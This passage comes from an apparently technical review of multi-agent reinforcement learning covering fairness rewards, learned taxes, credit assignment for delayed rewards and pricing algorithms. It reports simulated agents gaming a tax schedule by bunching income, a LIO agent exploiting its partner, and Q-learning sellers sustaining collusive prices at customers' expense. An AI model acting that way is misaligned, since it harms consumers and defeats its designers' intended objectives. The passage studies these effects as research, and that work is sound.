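| Agent's average reward | Distance from the group average | Fairness-efficiency reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0% | 2.25 |
| 0.180 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 0.280 | 24% | 0.65 |

An agent at 0.280 can raise its reward by letting others use the resource, and an agent at 0.180 can do so by using it more. To learn this, each agent needs the group average, but not what any particular rival earned. In one test, agents estimated the average by exchanging figures with nearby agents, and the results were about as good as with the exact average.

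Jiang and Lu found it hard to train a single policy on this reward, because the right action depends on whether the agent is ahead or behind. So they gave each agent a controller that chooses among four policies every 25 or 50 steps. One policy learns to maximise the game's ordinary reward, and the others learn a variety of other behaviours. After training on the fairness-efficiency reward, the controller usually chose the first policy when the agent was behind and one of the others when the agent was ahead.

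They compared several designs in a game where four agents share one resource:

| What each agent maximises | Use of the resource | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 96% | 0.35 |
| Its own reward with envy and guilt | 72% | 0.74 |
| The group's average reward | 84% | 0.70 |
| The worst-off agent's reward | 47% | 0.94 |
| Fairness-efficiency reward, with controller | 90% | 0.98 |
| Fairness-efficiency reward, without controller | 57% | 0.96 |

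The index values are approximate conversions from the coefficient of variation, which Jiang and Lu report as an average over five runs.

The design with the controller had 6 percentage points less use but was much fairer. Adding the controller changed use a lot even though the reward stayed the same, which suggests that an agent's algorithm can matter as much as its incentives.

The comparison with envy and guilt may be unfair. Jiang and Lu used the weights that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for other games, and their formula compares rewards within each step, without smoothing them over time. Only one agent can use the resource at a time, so the other three always receive an envy penalty, no matter how fairly the agents take turns.

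### Agents that pay one another

Agents can also change each other's rewards without any central designer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, studied agents that learn how much to pay others. The rewards are:

recipient's reward = own reward from the game + payments from other agents

payer's objective = own reward from the next game − α × payments made

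The weight α sets how heavily payments count against the payer. Neither formula includes fairness or the group's total reward, so each agent pays others only to increase its own reward.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Escape Room. An agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, which gives that agent a reward of −1. With two selfish agents, neither has an incentive to pull the lever. If one offers the other 1.5 to do it, the agent at the lever gains 0.5 and the agent at the door gains 8.5, for a total of 9.

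An ordinary reinforcement learner has trouble discovering this because the recipient has to learn from a payment, often over several games, before its behaviour changes. The payer gives up reward in one game but benefits only in later games. Ordinary algorithms maximise reward within a single game, so even a discount factor of 1 would not solve this problem.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, LIO, handles the delay by modelling how the recipient learns. It calculates how a change in the payment would have changed the recipient's latest update, and uses the next game to estimate how that update affected the payer's reward. It then adjusts the payments to increase that reward.

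In 20 runs of Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible totals, which are 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Ordinary learners with an added option to give rewards sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward from the game was close to that of a pair trained centrally to maximise the total.

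Private incentives are also the weakness of this design. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The LIO agent defected while inducing the other to cooperate, so their joint reward was near −3 instead of the −2 they would have earned by both cooperating. When both agents used LIO, they learned to cooperate. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

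LIO also needs information that competitors may not want to share. One version has direct access to how the other agents learn. A decentralised version estimates their policies instead, but still needs their observations and rewards. It also solved Escape Room, though more slowly.

### Taxes set by a learning planner

A tax changes what agents earn without making them care about anyone else. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, simulated a small economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each agent wants money but dislikes work. A planner, which is itself a reinforcement learner, sets the tax rates for every 100-step period in a game of 1,000 steps. At the end of each period, the system collects taxes and divides the revenue equally:

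income after tax = income − tax + total tax / number of agents

The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which they define mainly as equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the agents' total income. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all agents have the same amount.

Suppose four agents face a flat tax of 50%:

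| Incomes before tax | Incomes after tax | Total | Equality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 20, 20, 20, with no tax | 100, 20, 20, 20 | 160 | 0.50 | 80 |
| 100, 20, 20, 20 | 70, 30, 30, 30 | 160 | 0.75 | 120 |
| 60, 20, 20, 20 | 45, 25, 25, 25 | 120 | 0.83 | 100 |

An agent keeps 62.5% of each extra coin it earns, counting its quarter share of the redistributed tax, so it may work less. In the last row, the top earner's lower income cancels half the welfare gain. The planner has to find tax rates that improve equality without discouraging too much work.

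In the 2020 simulations, the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. The product of equality and productivity was 16% higher than under taxes set by a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. That formula bases rates on the distribution of incomes and how strongly people change their earnings in response to taxes.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, repeated the comparison after tuning the Saez formula for the simulated economy. The learned taxes then beat it by 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. In a one-step economy that met the formula's assumptions, the two performed about the same. This makes it more plausible that the advantage in the larger economy was real and came from interactions that the formula ignores. For example, raising the tax rate on the highest earner made that agent buy fewer materials,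 which reduced the incomes of the poorer agents who sold them.

The agents also learned to reduce their tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next, which worked because the planner set higher rates on middle incomes than on some higher ones. Suppose the tax is 60% on income between 40 and 160, and 20% on everything else. An agent that earns 120 in each of two periods pays 112 in tax. If it earns 240 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays 96. Designers who use late rewards may see similar behaviour whenever the reward depends on totals over a fixed period.

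Despite this behaviour, the learned taxes produced higher welfare, but only by the planner's chosen measure. The ranking of the other taxes also depended on the measure. The Saez taxes always did better than a simplified US federal tax when welfare was a weighted average of the agents' utilities, but often did worse when welfare was equality multiplied by productivity.

A language model can also be the planner that designs the taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that such a planner achieved a better social outcome than the Saez taxes, but it doesn't show how the timing of a payment affects agents' behavior.

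### When fairness costs output and when it adds to it

Fairness reduces total output when an equal division requires the most productive agents to do less. Zheng and colleagues found that complete redistribution made incomes almost equal but productivity very low. In the Harvest experiments of Ivanov and colleagues, Q-learning agents collected the most apples with λ at 1, but shared them unevenly. Lowering λ to 0.9 made the division much fairer, but the agents learned more slowly and collected slightly fewer apples.

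In other games, inequality itself is wasteful. Jiang and Lu simulated a factory in which each of five agents makes a different part, and a finished product needs all five. Selfish agents completed 19 products, while agents with the fairness-efficiency reward completed 48 because they made similar numbers of each part and had fewer left over.

They also tested ten agents that grow larger and faster with each target they catch, which makes further catches easier:

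| | Selfish agents | Fairness-efficiency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Total catches | 791 | 830 |
| Least successful agent | 1 | 79 |
| Most successful agent | 202 | 94 |

The gain in the total is small compared with the variation between runs, but the gain in equality is not. Greater equality at least did not reduce the total here, probably because ten medium-sized agents spread over the area can catch as much as a few large ones.

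The six-bidder auction may be closer to these games than to the simulated tax economy, since its bidders could all gain by taking turns.

### Group rewards and free-riding

An agent that receives only its own reward has an incentive to let others do the cleaning. Giving every agent the group's total reward removes that incentive, but an agent can then be rewarded for others' work. Hughes and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem and cite it as a reason not to train agents on the group's total reward.

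Experimental results differ on how serious this is. In Jiang and Lu's simulation, ten agents trained on the group average caught 527 targets, compared with 791 for selfish agents. In their simulated factory, agents trained on the group average completed only 9 products. But Ivanov and colleagues got their best results in Harvest with a shared total. The learning algorithms and the games both differed, so it is hard to tell which caused the different results.

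A reward based on each agent's own position avoids some of this difficulty. In Jiang and Lu's design, an agent that takes too much loses reward even if the rest of the group is doing well. However, the designer has to supply more information, because every agent needs to know the group average as well as its own earnings. Giving agents a single fairness score discloses less information but provides each agent with less guidance.

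### Fixed and changing weights

A fixed weight λ is simple, but no single value was best across these experiments. Actor-critic agents in Eldorado did best with λ at 0.5, while agents in Harvest collected the most apples with λ at 1. Q-learning agents in Eldorado mostly avoided fighting when λ was above 0.3, but survived much less well when it was 0.3 or lower. A small error in the weight may therefore matter much more in some ranges than in others.

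A designer could instead adjust the reward as the agents learn, but this gives the agents one more thing that changes during training. Zheng and colleagues had to introduce taxes gradually. In the 2020 version, agents first trained without taxes. The planner could then set rates of up to 10%, and this cap rose to 100% over the next 54 million training steps. Otherwise, high and erratic taxes could have made even good actions look unprofitable.

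The rewards that LIO agents gave each other also changed in unhelpful ways. In Cleanup, the agent that picked apples at first rewarded its partner much more for successful cleaning than for failed attempts. After 40,000 games, it was rewarding failed attempts too, possibly because its partner had learned to clean so reliably that it had too few failures to learn from. Yang and colleagues also warn that the penalty for giving rewards could push those rewards to zero before their benefits become visible.

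None of these studies shows whether changing the weight is better than choosing a good fixed weight. The learned taxes beat the fixed US schedule, for example, but they also had different rates, which could explain the improvement. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes it as unresolved how the speed of reward adaptation relates to the stability of learning.

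### Which experiments test delay

Several of these designs involve long-run outcomes, but that alone does not make them tests of a late reward:

| Study | When the added reward or tax arrives | Did the timing change on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | At every step, or after a delay | Yes |
| Ivanov and colleagues | At every step, or through estimates of later rewards | No |
| Jiang and Lu | Every 25 or 50 steps | No |
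| Yang and colleagues | At every step | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Every 100 steps | No |

Jiang and Lu come closest to a second test. Their controller plans over longer intervals, and it improved results without any change to the reward. But their method also gave agents a separate policy for pursuing ordinary rewards, which may explain the improvement. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the recipient gets the money immediately, and the delay affects how the payer learns about its payments.

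Zheng and colleagues could use the simulated economy to test the effect of timing more cleanly, by collecting and redistributing a flat tax after every sale, every 100 steps or once at the end. For the same behaviour, each agent would pay and receive the same total in all three versions, so any difference in what the agents learned would have to come from the timing.

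## Experiments on tracing a late reward to actions and agents

Hughes and colleagues' social reward stopped working for ordinary learners when it arrived late. Researchers have developed several methods for tracing a late reward to earlier actions, to individual agents, or, in a few cases, to both. Nearly all the experiments use single agents or cooperative teams, so they don't establish whether the methods would help rival bidders.

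### 900 decisions behind one number

Six bidders together make up to 900 decisions in a 150-step game, but receive only one fairness score at the end. A simplified model shows how little they can learn from it. In the model, each decision is a choice between a good option, which adds 1 to the final score, and a bad option, which subtracts 1. At first, the bidders choose at random.

A single decision then changes the score by 2. The other 899 decisions also change it. Their effects partly cancel, but typically still add or subtract about √899, or 30. To find out which option is better in step 3, a bidder has to compare the average score of games where it chose one option with the average of games where it chose the other. With n games split evenly, the standard error of that comparison is 2 × 30/√n. It takes about 3,600 games for the true difference of 2 to be twice the standard error.

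With a signal that mixes in fewer decisions, the bidder needs fewer games:

| What the signal adds up | Other decisions mixed in | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| All six bidders, whole game | 899 | About 3,600 |
| One bidder, whole game | 149 | About 600 |
| All six bidders, one step | 5 | About 20 |
| One bidder, one step | 0 | 2 |

Separating the steps helps more than separating the bidders here because there are more steps than bidders. Real learners may need fewer games, since each game gives information about all 900 decisions and a neural network can pool what it learns from similar situations. But they may need more, because many decisions barely affect the score and the rivals do not keep choosing at random.

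In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make the same point about teams in general. An agent's update depends on an estimate of how much better than usual things went. They split this estimate into a part due to the agent and a part due to its teammates, and treat the teammates' part as noise.

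Unrelated rewards that arrive in the meantime also make a late reward harder to learn from. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) analyses tasks where an agent does something useful, collects unrelated rewards for a while, and is rewarded for the useful action at the end. Without discounting, the signal-to-noise ratio of the learning signal falls roughly in inverse proportion to the variance of the unrelated rewards, once that variance is large. A bidder's ordinary profits could obscure a late fairness score in the same way.

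### Splitting the final reward over time

The two standard ways of learning from later rewards both have trouble with delay. Temporal-difference methods update the estimate for each step from the estimate for the next one, so a final reward changes earlier estimates only gradually. Monte Carlo methods average whole returns, so every unrelated reward adds noise. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates a temporal-difference method needs to correct its errors grows exponentially with the delay. For Monte Carlo methods, the number of estimates that a late reward makes noisier can also grow exponentially.

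Their method, RUDDER, turns the problem into one of prediction. A neural network with a memory reads finished games and learns to predict the final reward at every step. RUDDER then pays the agent the change in the prediction after each step, and pays any remaining prediction error at the end. For a short game with a final fairness score of 0.58, the payments could be:

| Moment | Predicted final score | Payment |
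|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| After step 4 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| End of game | 0.58 (actual) | 0.03 |

The step rewards add up to the original 0.58, so the best policies stay the same. With perfect predictions, a learner could ignore later rewards and average the immediate reward for each action. The step rewards also distinguish helpful steps from harmful ones. The reward for step 4 is negative because that step lowered the expected score, whereas DRACO2's attention weights could show only that it was relevant.

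With a discount factor of 1, these rewards are arithmetically the same as potential-based shaping with the predicted score as the potential. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with shaping methods whose potentials were fixed in advance, whereas RUDDER keeps revising its predictions as it learns.

One test by Arjona-Medina and colleagues has 20 moves, of which only the first two matter. The right pair gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right pair much sooner than the standard and shaping methods, and its lead grew exponentially with the delay. The results were less clear on 52 Atari video games, where RUDDER learned faster than a standard algorithm on 32 and finished with higher scores on 29, just over half. Its gains were considerable on four games that the researchers picked for their delayed rewards.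 They warn that the network has difficulty with very long sequences and that its errors can create misleading rewards.

Later methods simplified the prediction. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share of the final reward. This doesn't distinguish between steps within a single game, but actions that are more common in good games still receive a higher reward on average. Another method fits the final reward using a random sample of steps, which takes less computation but gives a less accurate estimate.

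### Sending value back through memory

Hung and colleagues took a different approach, called temporal value transport. In one of their tasks, an agent can pick up a key, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples, then reaches a door that opens only with the key. At 15 steps per second, collecting apples takes 450 steps. With a discount factor of 0.96, which some of their agents used, a reward 450 steps away keeps about a hundred-millionth of its weight.

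Value transport bridges the gap in three steps:

1. The agent stores a summary of every step in memory.
2. At the door, it searches its memory for anything that helps it predict the coming reward, such as having picked up the key.
3. If the match is strong enough, the algorithm adds part of the predicted value at the door to the reward of the remembered step.

The added reward is α × w × V, where V is the predicted value, w is the weight the search gave to the memory, and α is a discount for the whole jump. With V = 10, w = 0.8 and α = 0.9, picking up the key earns an extra 7.2, no matter how many steps have passed.

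When each apple was worth five points, only the agent with value transport reliably learned to fetch the key. Agents without it could learn the task with a discount factor of 1, but only if the apple rewards varied little. Value transport reduced the variance of the learning signal during the key phase by nearly two orders of magnitude.

Value transport can also link unrelated events. On a set of tasks that did not need it, it made little difference overall but slightly reduced performance on one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that it does not guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

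Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, propose a more precise rule for actions that gather information. The rule credits an observation only for how much it improves a later decision. Suppose a bidder joins an auction just to see the final price, and knowing that price raises the bidder's later profit from 10 to 14. The first bid should earn credit for 4, not 14. When several observations provide the same information, the first one gets the credit. They have proved that their estimate cannot exceed the true value if its inputs are exact, but have not yet implemented it.

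### Comparing the outcome with and without an agent

The methods above do not identify which agent produced a result. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a classic solution from Wolpert and Tumer, the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if the agent had not acted. The other agents' contributions appear in both terms, so much of their noise cancels. The second term does not depend on what the agent did, so the agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's reward.

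In the auction, the team's reward would be the fairness score. Take the earlier example of one bidder with 30 and five with 10 each, and suppose that the last job of the game pays 10:

| Winner | Who would have won otherwise | Index with the winner's bid | Index without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | Nobody | 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| The leader | A trailing bidder | 0.64 | 0.79 | −0.15 |
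| A trailing bidder | The leader | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| A trailing bidder | Another trailing bidder | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |

A trailing bidder can earn 0.15 or nothing for the same win, depending on which rival would otherwise have won. Calculating the difference reward therefore requires a good model of the other bidders.

Tumer and Agogino obtained the missing outcomes by running their air traffic simulator once more for each agent. Testing every decision in the auction separately would take up to 900 extra runs per game. A counterfactual critic avoids these runs. It is a neural network that sees all the agents' actions during training and predicts the team's return for each action one agent could have taken. In a well-known version called COMA, the agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus its average prediction, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each action:

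| Action | Probability | Predicted fairness | Credit if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid high | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.038 |
| Bid low | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.022 |
| Stay out | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.062 |

The weighted average is 0.738. If the bidder bids high, the critic gets data only on what happened after that bid. It has to use other situations to estimate what would have happened if the bidder had stayed out.

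Difference rewards can also miss contributions when one agent could replace another. Suppose agents A, B and C all take part in a task that gives the team a reward of 12 if A and at least one of the others take part. Removing A would reduce the reward to zero, but removing only B or only C would not change it. B and C therefore each receive a difference reward of zero, although the team needs one of them.

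Shapley values handle this case better. An agent's Shapley value is the increase in reward it causes when the agents join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Agent A completes the team in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the shares are 8, 2 and 2, which add up to the 12 the team earned. The amount of calculation grows quickly with team size. Six agents can join in 720 orders, so methods for larger teams usually average over a sample of orders.

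### Four kinds of credit in a simulated wildfire

Moghaddasi tested exact and learned credit in a simulation where eight agents fight a wildfire. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft each choose one of 20 actions per step for up to 100 steps, so a fire can involve 800 decisions, almost as many as the auction. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with a different action and the same random events. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better:

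| Feedback | What an agent learns from | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The burning added in each step, the same for everyone | 26.6% |
| Local reward | The number of cells it treated on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Learned credit | The estimate of a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |
| Exact difference reward | The burning that its own treatment prevented in that step | 20.9% |

Each score summarises eight training runs, tested on 30 new fires. The exact difference reward beat the other three in every matched set of runs. It also did best after two changes to the rules, scoring 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared reward.

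The critics failed even though they predicted the team's return well, explaining over 90% of its variation in the tests. The credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times larger than the effects measured by replay. The return depends mostly on how the fire is going, and a single action changes the return very little, so a small prediction error can be larger than the action's whole effect.

The learning algorithm rescales credit, so credit that is merely too large might do no harm. But the critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training. In many of the cases Moghaddasi checked, the critics gave different credit to actions that led to identical outcomes in every replay. A cap on the agents' action scores stopped learning in half of the learned-credit runs, but removing the cap did not improve the result.

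Even when Moghaddasi used exact replay to run each action up to 256 times to the end of the fire, the estimates were too noisy to show whether one critic had ranked the actions correctly. The replays also had to share random events. In an earlier version of the simulation, the variance of an agent's credit was 934 times larger when the replays with and without its treatment used different random events.

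The benchmark tests how well a method divides credit among agents more than how well it handles delayed rewards. The shared reward arrives at every step, and the exact difference reward counts only the burning that an agent prevents immediately. A crew that clears a strip gets no direct credit if the strip stops the fire ten steps later. A version that revealed the burn score only at the end would be closer to the problem the bidders face.

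### Splitting one reward over time and agents

Kapoor and colleagues designed TAR² to handle both problems at once. It divides the final reward R among all the agents and steps:

reward for agent i in step t = agent weight × step weight × R

The step weights add up to 1 over the game, and the agent weights add up to 1 within each step. With a fairness score of 0.9, a step weight of 0.02 and an agent weight of 0.5, an agent receives 0.009 for that step.

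To split the final reward, a neural network takes all the agents' observations and actions and learns to predict contributions that add up to that reward. In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) approximate Shapley shares between agents and also give the network information about how the game ended. They report that TAR² learned faster and performed better than two earlier redistribution methods in simulated battles and football. Once the agents have their own rewards, they can use single-agent learning algorithms, so only the network that divides the reward needs data from all of them.

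A network can predict the total reward well and still divide it wrongly among the agents. If two agents share a reward of 0.9, the network fits that game equally well by giving them 0.6 and 0.3 or the reverse. It can separate their contributions only by comparing games in which they behaved differently. In the wildfire benchmark, the critics' accurate predictions of the team's return similarly did not give accurate credit.

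According to Kapoor and colleagues, TAR² preserves the best policies because it is a form of potential-based shaping. The introduction to the 2024 paper claims only that some redistribution functions have this form. Weights that add up to 1 do not guarantee this form. Suppose an agent receives the team's reward plus its own share of the redistributed reward. It gets 11 if the team reward is 10 and its share is 10%, but 12 if the team reward is 8 and its share is 50%. An agent whose actions affect its share could therefore gain by making the team worse off. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the total it adds does not depend on the agent's actions.

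Splitting the reward also weakens it for agents with private payoffs. If each bidder received only a sixth of the fairness score, the leader in the earlier example would need a weight of 540 instead of 90.

When a task divides into separate parts, a designer can write the potentials by hand. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect tokens in locked rooms, where one agent must stand on a button to let another through. The team earns a reward only when every agent has finished its task. Each agent's potential rises from 0 to 1 when that agent finishes, so it gets prompt feedback. Rewarding an agent directly for finishing would discourage it from helping others, but potential-based shaping does not change which team behaviour is best. Without the extra feedback, the agents did not learn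 that behaviour reliably. However, the method requires agents to see the full state and all the assigned tasks. Fairness also does not divide into parts that each bidder can complete alone.

### Dense rewards that fade out

A designer can also give agents frequent rewards at first and then withdraw them. Bansal and colleagues did this in 2018 with simulated bodies that learned contests such as sumo wrestling. Early in training, the agents earned rewards for basic skills such as moving and staying upright. These rewards gradually shrank to zero, while the reward for the final result grew:

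reward = α × frequent reward + (1 − α) × final result

The weight α falls from 1 to 0, and for most of training only the result counts. This helps agents discover skills they would rarely find by chance.

The frequent rewards do not have to be potential-based, because they are temporary. In the auction, a broker could at first give trailing bidders a bonus for each win, then phase it out. The fairness score would then have to maintain the new behaviour by itself. The bidders may keep taking turns if doing so earns everyone more, but the old behaviour may return if the leader can gain by taking extra jobs and the fairness score has too little weight to stop it.

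Bahrpeyma points out that stored experience complicates guarantees for rewards that change during training. For example, a learner that reuses stored games may keep learning from a bonus the broker has withdrawn, unless it recalculates the old rewards.

### Rivals with private goals

Most of these methods assume that the agents share a reward and that a trainer can see what they all do. The first assumption is partly true in the auction, because all six bidders receive the same fairness score. A designer could trace that score to actions and agents and leave the private payoffs alone. Getting the necessary information is harder:

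| Method | What it needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | Finished games and their final scores | A bidder with its own history, or the broker with all the payments |
| Value transport | One agent's memories | Each bidder |
| Exact difference reward | A simulator that includes every agent | The broker, but only for one job at a time |
| Counterfactual critic | Every agent's actions | The broker, using the bids it receives |
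| TAR² | Every agent's observations and actions | Nobody, unless the bidders share private data |

The broker's version of the difference reward is the most practical. For each job, the broker could remove the winner's bid, find the next-best bid and compare the two fairness scores. This requires no information about anyone's wealth or valuation. But the calculation assumes that the other bids would have stayed the same, and it ignores the later effects of a different bidder being busy and wealthier. The reward would also reveal information about rivals. In the earlier table, a reward of −0.15 instead of −0.12 would reveal to the leader that a trailing bidder had been ready to take the job.

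Better credit would help the leader learn the trade-off between earnings and fairness faster, but it would not give the leader a stronger reason to hold back. Winning the last job earns it 10 and lowers the fairness score by 0.15, so it gains from winning unless the weight on fairness exceeds about 66. With a lower weight, it would learn to take the job even if tracing were perfect.

### Credit that goes out of date

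The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the other bidders kept behaving the same way. If they are learning too, the credit for an action can change before a bidder has measured it.

Suppose two bidders have received 30 each and the other four have received 10 each, and one of the leaders stays out of an auction for a final job worth 10. If a trailing bidder takes the job, the fairness index ends at 0.81. If the other leader takes it, the index ends at 0.70, the same as if the first leader had won. Staying out therefore raises the index by 0.11 in the first case and doesn't change it in the second.

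At first, a trailing bidder might take the job 80% of the time, which makes staying out worth 0.09 on average. If the other leader learns to bid more aggressively and the trailing bidder takes the job only 20% of the time, staying out is worth 0.02. A bidder that weights both periods equally would estimate 0.06, which is too low for the first period and too high for the second.

Using only recent games keeps the estimate up to date but makes it noisier. A bidder that needs 3,600 games to measure the effect of a decision cannot do so if its rivals change their behaviour every 500 games. RUDDER and a critic both have this problem if they train on stored games from before the change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that extending stored experience to several learning agents is not straightforward.

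Reducing the noise is therefore even more valuable when rivals are learning. A difference reward that the broker calculates from the current bids would be up to date, but it would still leave out the rivals' later reactions.

### What a bidder can work out from prices

Public prices alone are weak evidence of fairness. In a textbook first-price auction where the lowest bid wins, a final price of 12 shows that nobody bid less than 12. If six jobs in a row go for that price, one bidder could have won them all, which gives a fairness index of 0.17, or each bidder could have won once, which gives an index of 1.

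A bidder can do better by comparing the prices with its own income. If all jobs last equally long, the prices show the total paid, so it can calculate its share and the range in which the fairness index must lie:

| Bidder's share of all payments | Lowest possible index | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 0.23 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The index is lowest if one rival received all the remaining money and highest if the five rivals split it equally. A bidder with half the payments can infer that the outcome is unfair, while one with a sixth can infer almost nothing. This is useful for steering, because the leader is the bidder that most needs to change. But the leader cannot tell whether taking a smaller share would raise the index. If it cut its share from 50% to 40%, the index could rise to 0.72 if the rivals split the rest equally, or fall slightly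 to 0.32 if a single rival took it all.

The final score narrows this down. If a bidder with half the payments learns that the index was 0.5, it can work out that its rivals' income was as concentrated as if three of them had shared the other half equally. It still does not know which rivals earned the money or which of its own bids made the difference.

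## Evidence from pricing algorithms and advertising auctions

Unlike the auction bidders, sellers in many online markets can see exactly what each rival charges. Even without any social reward, this can let patient sellers keep prices high, as a cartel would, at their customers' expense.

Economists have looked for this behaviour in simulated markets and in German petrol station prices. In both settings, each seller pursues only its own profit. Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company, instead trained competing advertising bidders on a group reward and ran them in a live market.

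### Two sellers that learn their prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment, period after period. Each product costs 1 to make. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

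The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying neither product. Firm 1's reward is its profit, (p₁ − 1) × q₁. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both firms to charge about 1.47, which earns them 0.223 each. If they maximised their joint profit, they would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 each. Calvano and colleagues place each result between these two points:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

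A Q-learning agent sets each firm's price. It chooses among 15 prices and remembers only what both firms charged in the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations, so the agent keeps a table of 3,375 Q-values. It updates one of them after each period:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the next situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. An agent that earns 0.32 in every period should arrive at a Q-value of 0.32/(1 − 0.95) = 6.4. If its current estimate is 6 and the best estimate for the next situation is 6.4, one update raises the current estimate to 6.06.

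The agents choose prices at random at first and gradually stop experimenting. After 100,000 periods they still make about two-thirds of their choices at random, and after a million periods, about 2%. A session ends when neither agent's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%, and 85% in the main experiment. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

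### Punishment and patience

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the agents had failed to discover that undercutting was profitable. They took pairs of trained agents, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, from the shared price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both agents usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the agent that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit on average.

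After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further before returning to their earlier levels. Calvano and colleagues argue that the further cuts make sense as punishment, and that a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would not produce them.

Much as theory predicts, the profit gain fell smoothly with the discount factor γ, from over 80% to 16% at γ = 0.35. That 16% may overstate the cooperation, because the agents could choose from only 15 prices, and picking the nearest one above the competitive price would by itself produce a gain of about 12%. Below that value of γ, the gain rose slightly as γ fell. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the learning process, in which a lower γ gives recent experience more weight and makes the estimates less reliable while the agents are still exploring. Agents with no memory, which cannot respond to a price cut,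 also ended up close to the competitive price.

Patience therefore raised both agents' profits, as a social reward might have, although each agent was still rewarded only for its own profit. An experimenter who saw only the two profit curves could not tell whether the agents had become more patient or were now also rewarded for each other's profits.

More sellers made high prices harder to sustain, but the gain was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Part of the drop occurred because the agents had larger tables to learn, with over 750,000 Q-values each in the four-seller case, but explored no longer than before. With more exploration, the gain for three sellers rose to about 75%.

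### Threats or incomplete learning

Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes cast doubt on that explanation by finding high prices among agents that had no memory, and so could not punish undercutting, or that cared only about current profit, and so had no reason to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that these agents had explored badly. They started with Q-values that were far too high, a method known as optimistic initialisation. Each price the agent tries then disappoints it, so it moves on to another until its estimates match its profits. After that it stops exploring, and an agent that happened to test a low price while its rival was also testing low prices may never try it again. Calvano and colleagues compared this method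 with random exploration in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2:

| Agents | Random exploration | Optimistic initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost | Well above cost |
| One-period memory, γ near 0 | Competitive | High |
| One-period memory, high γ | High, with over 80% of monopoly profit | High |

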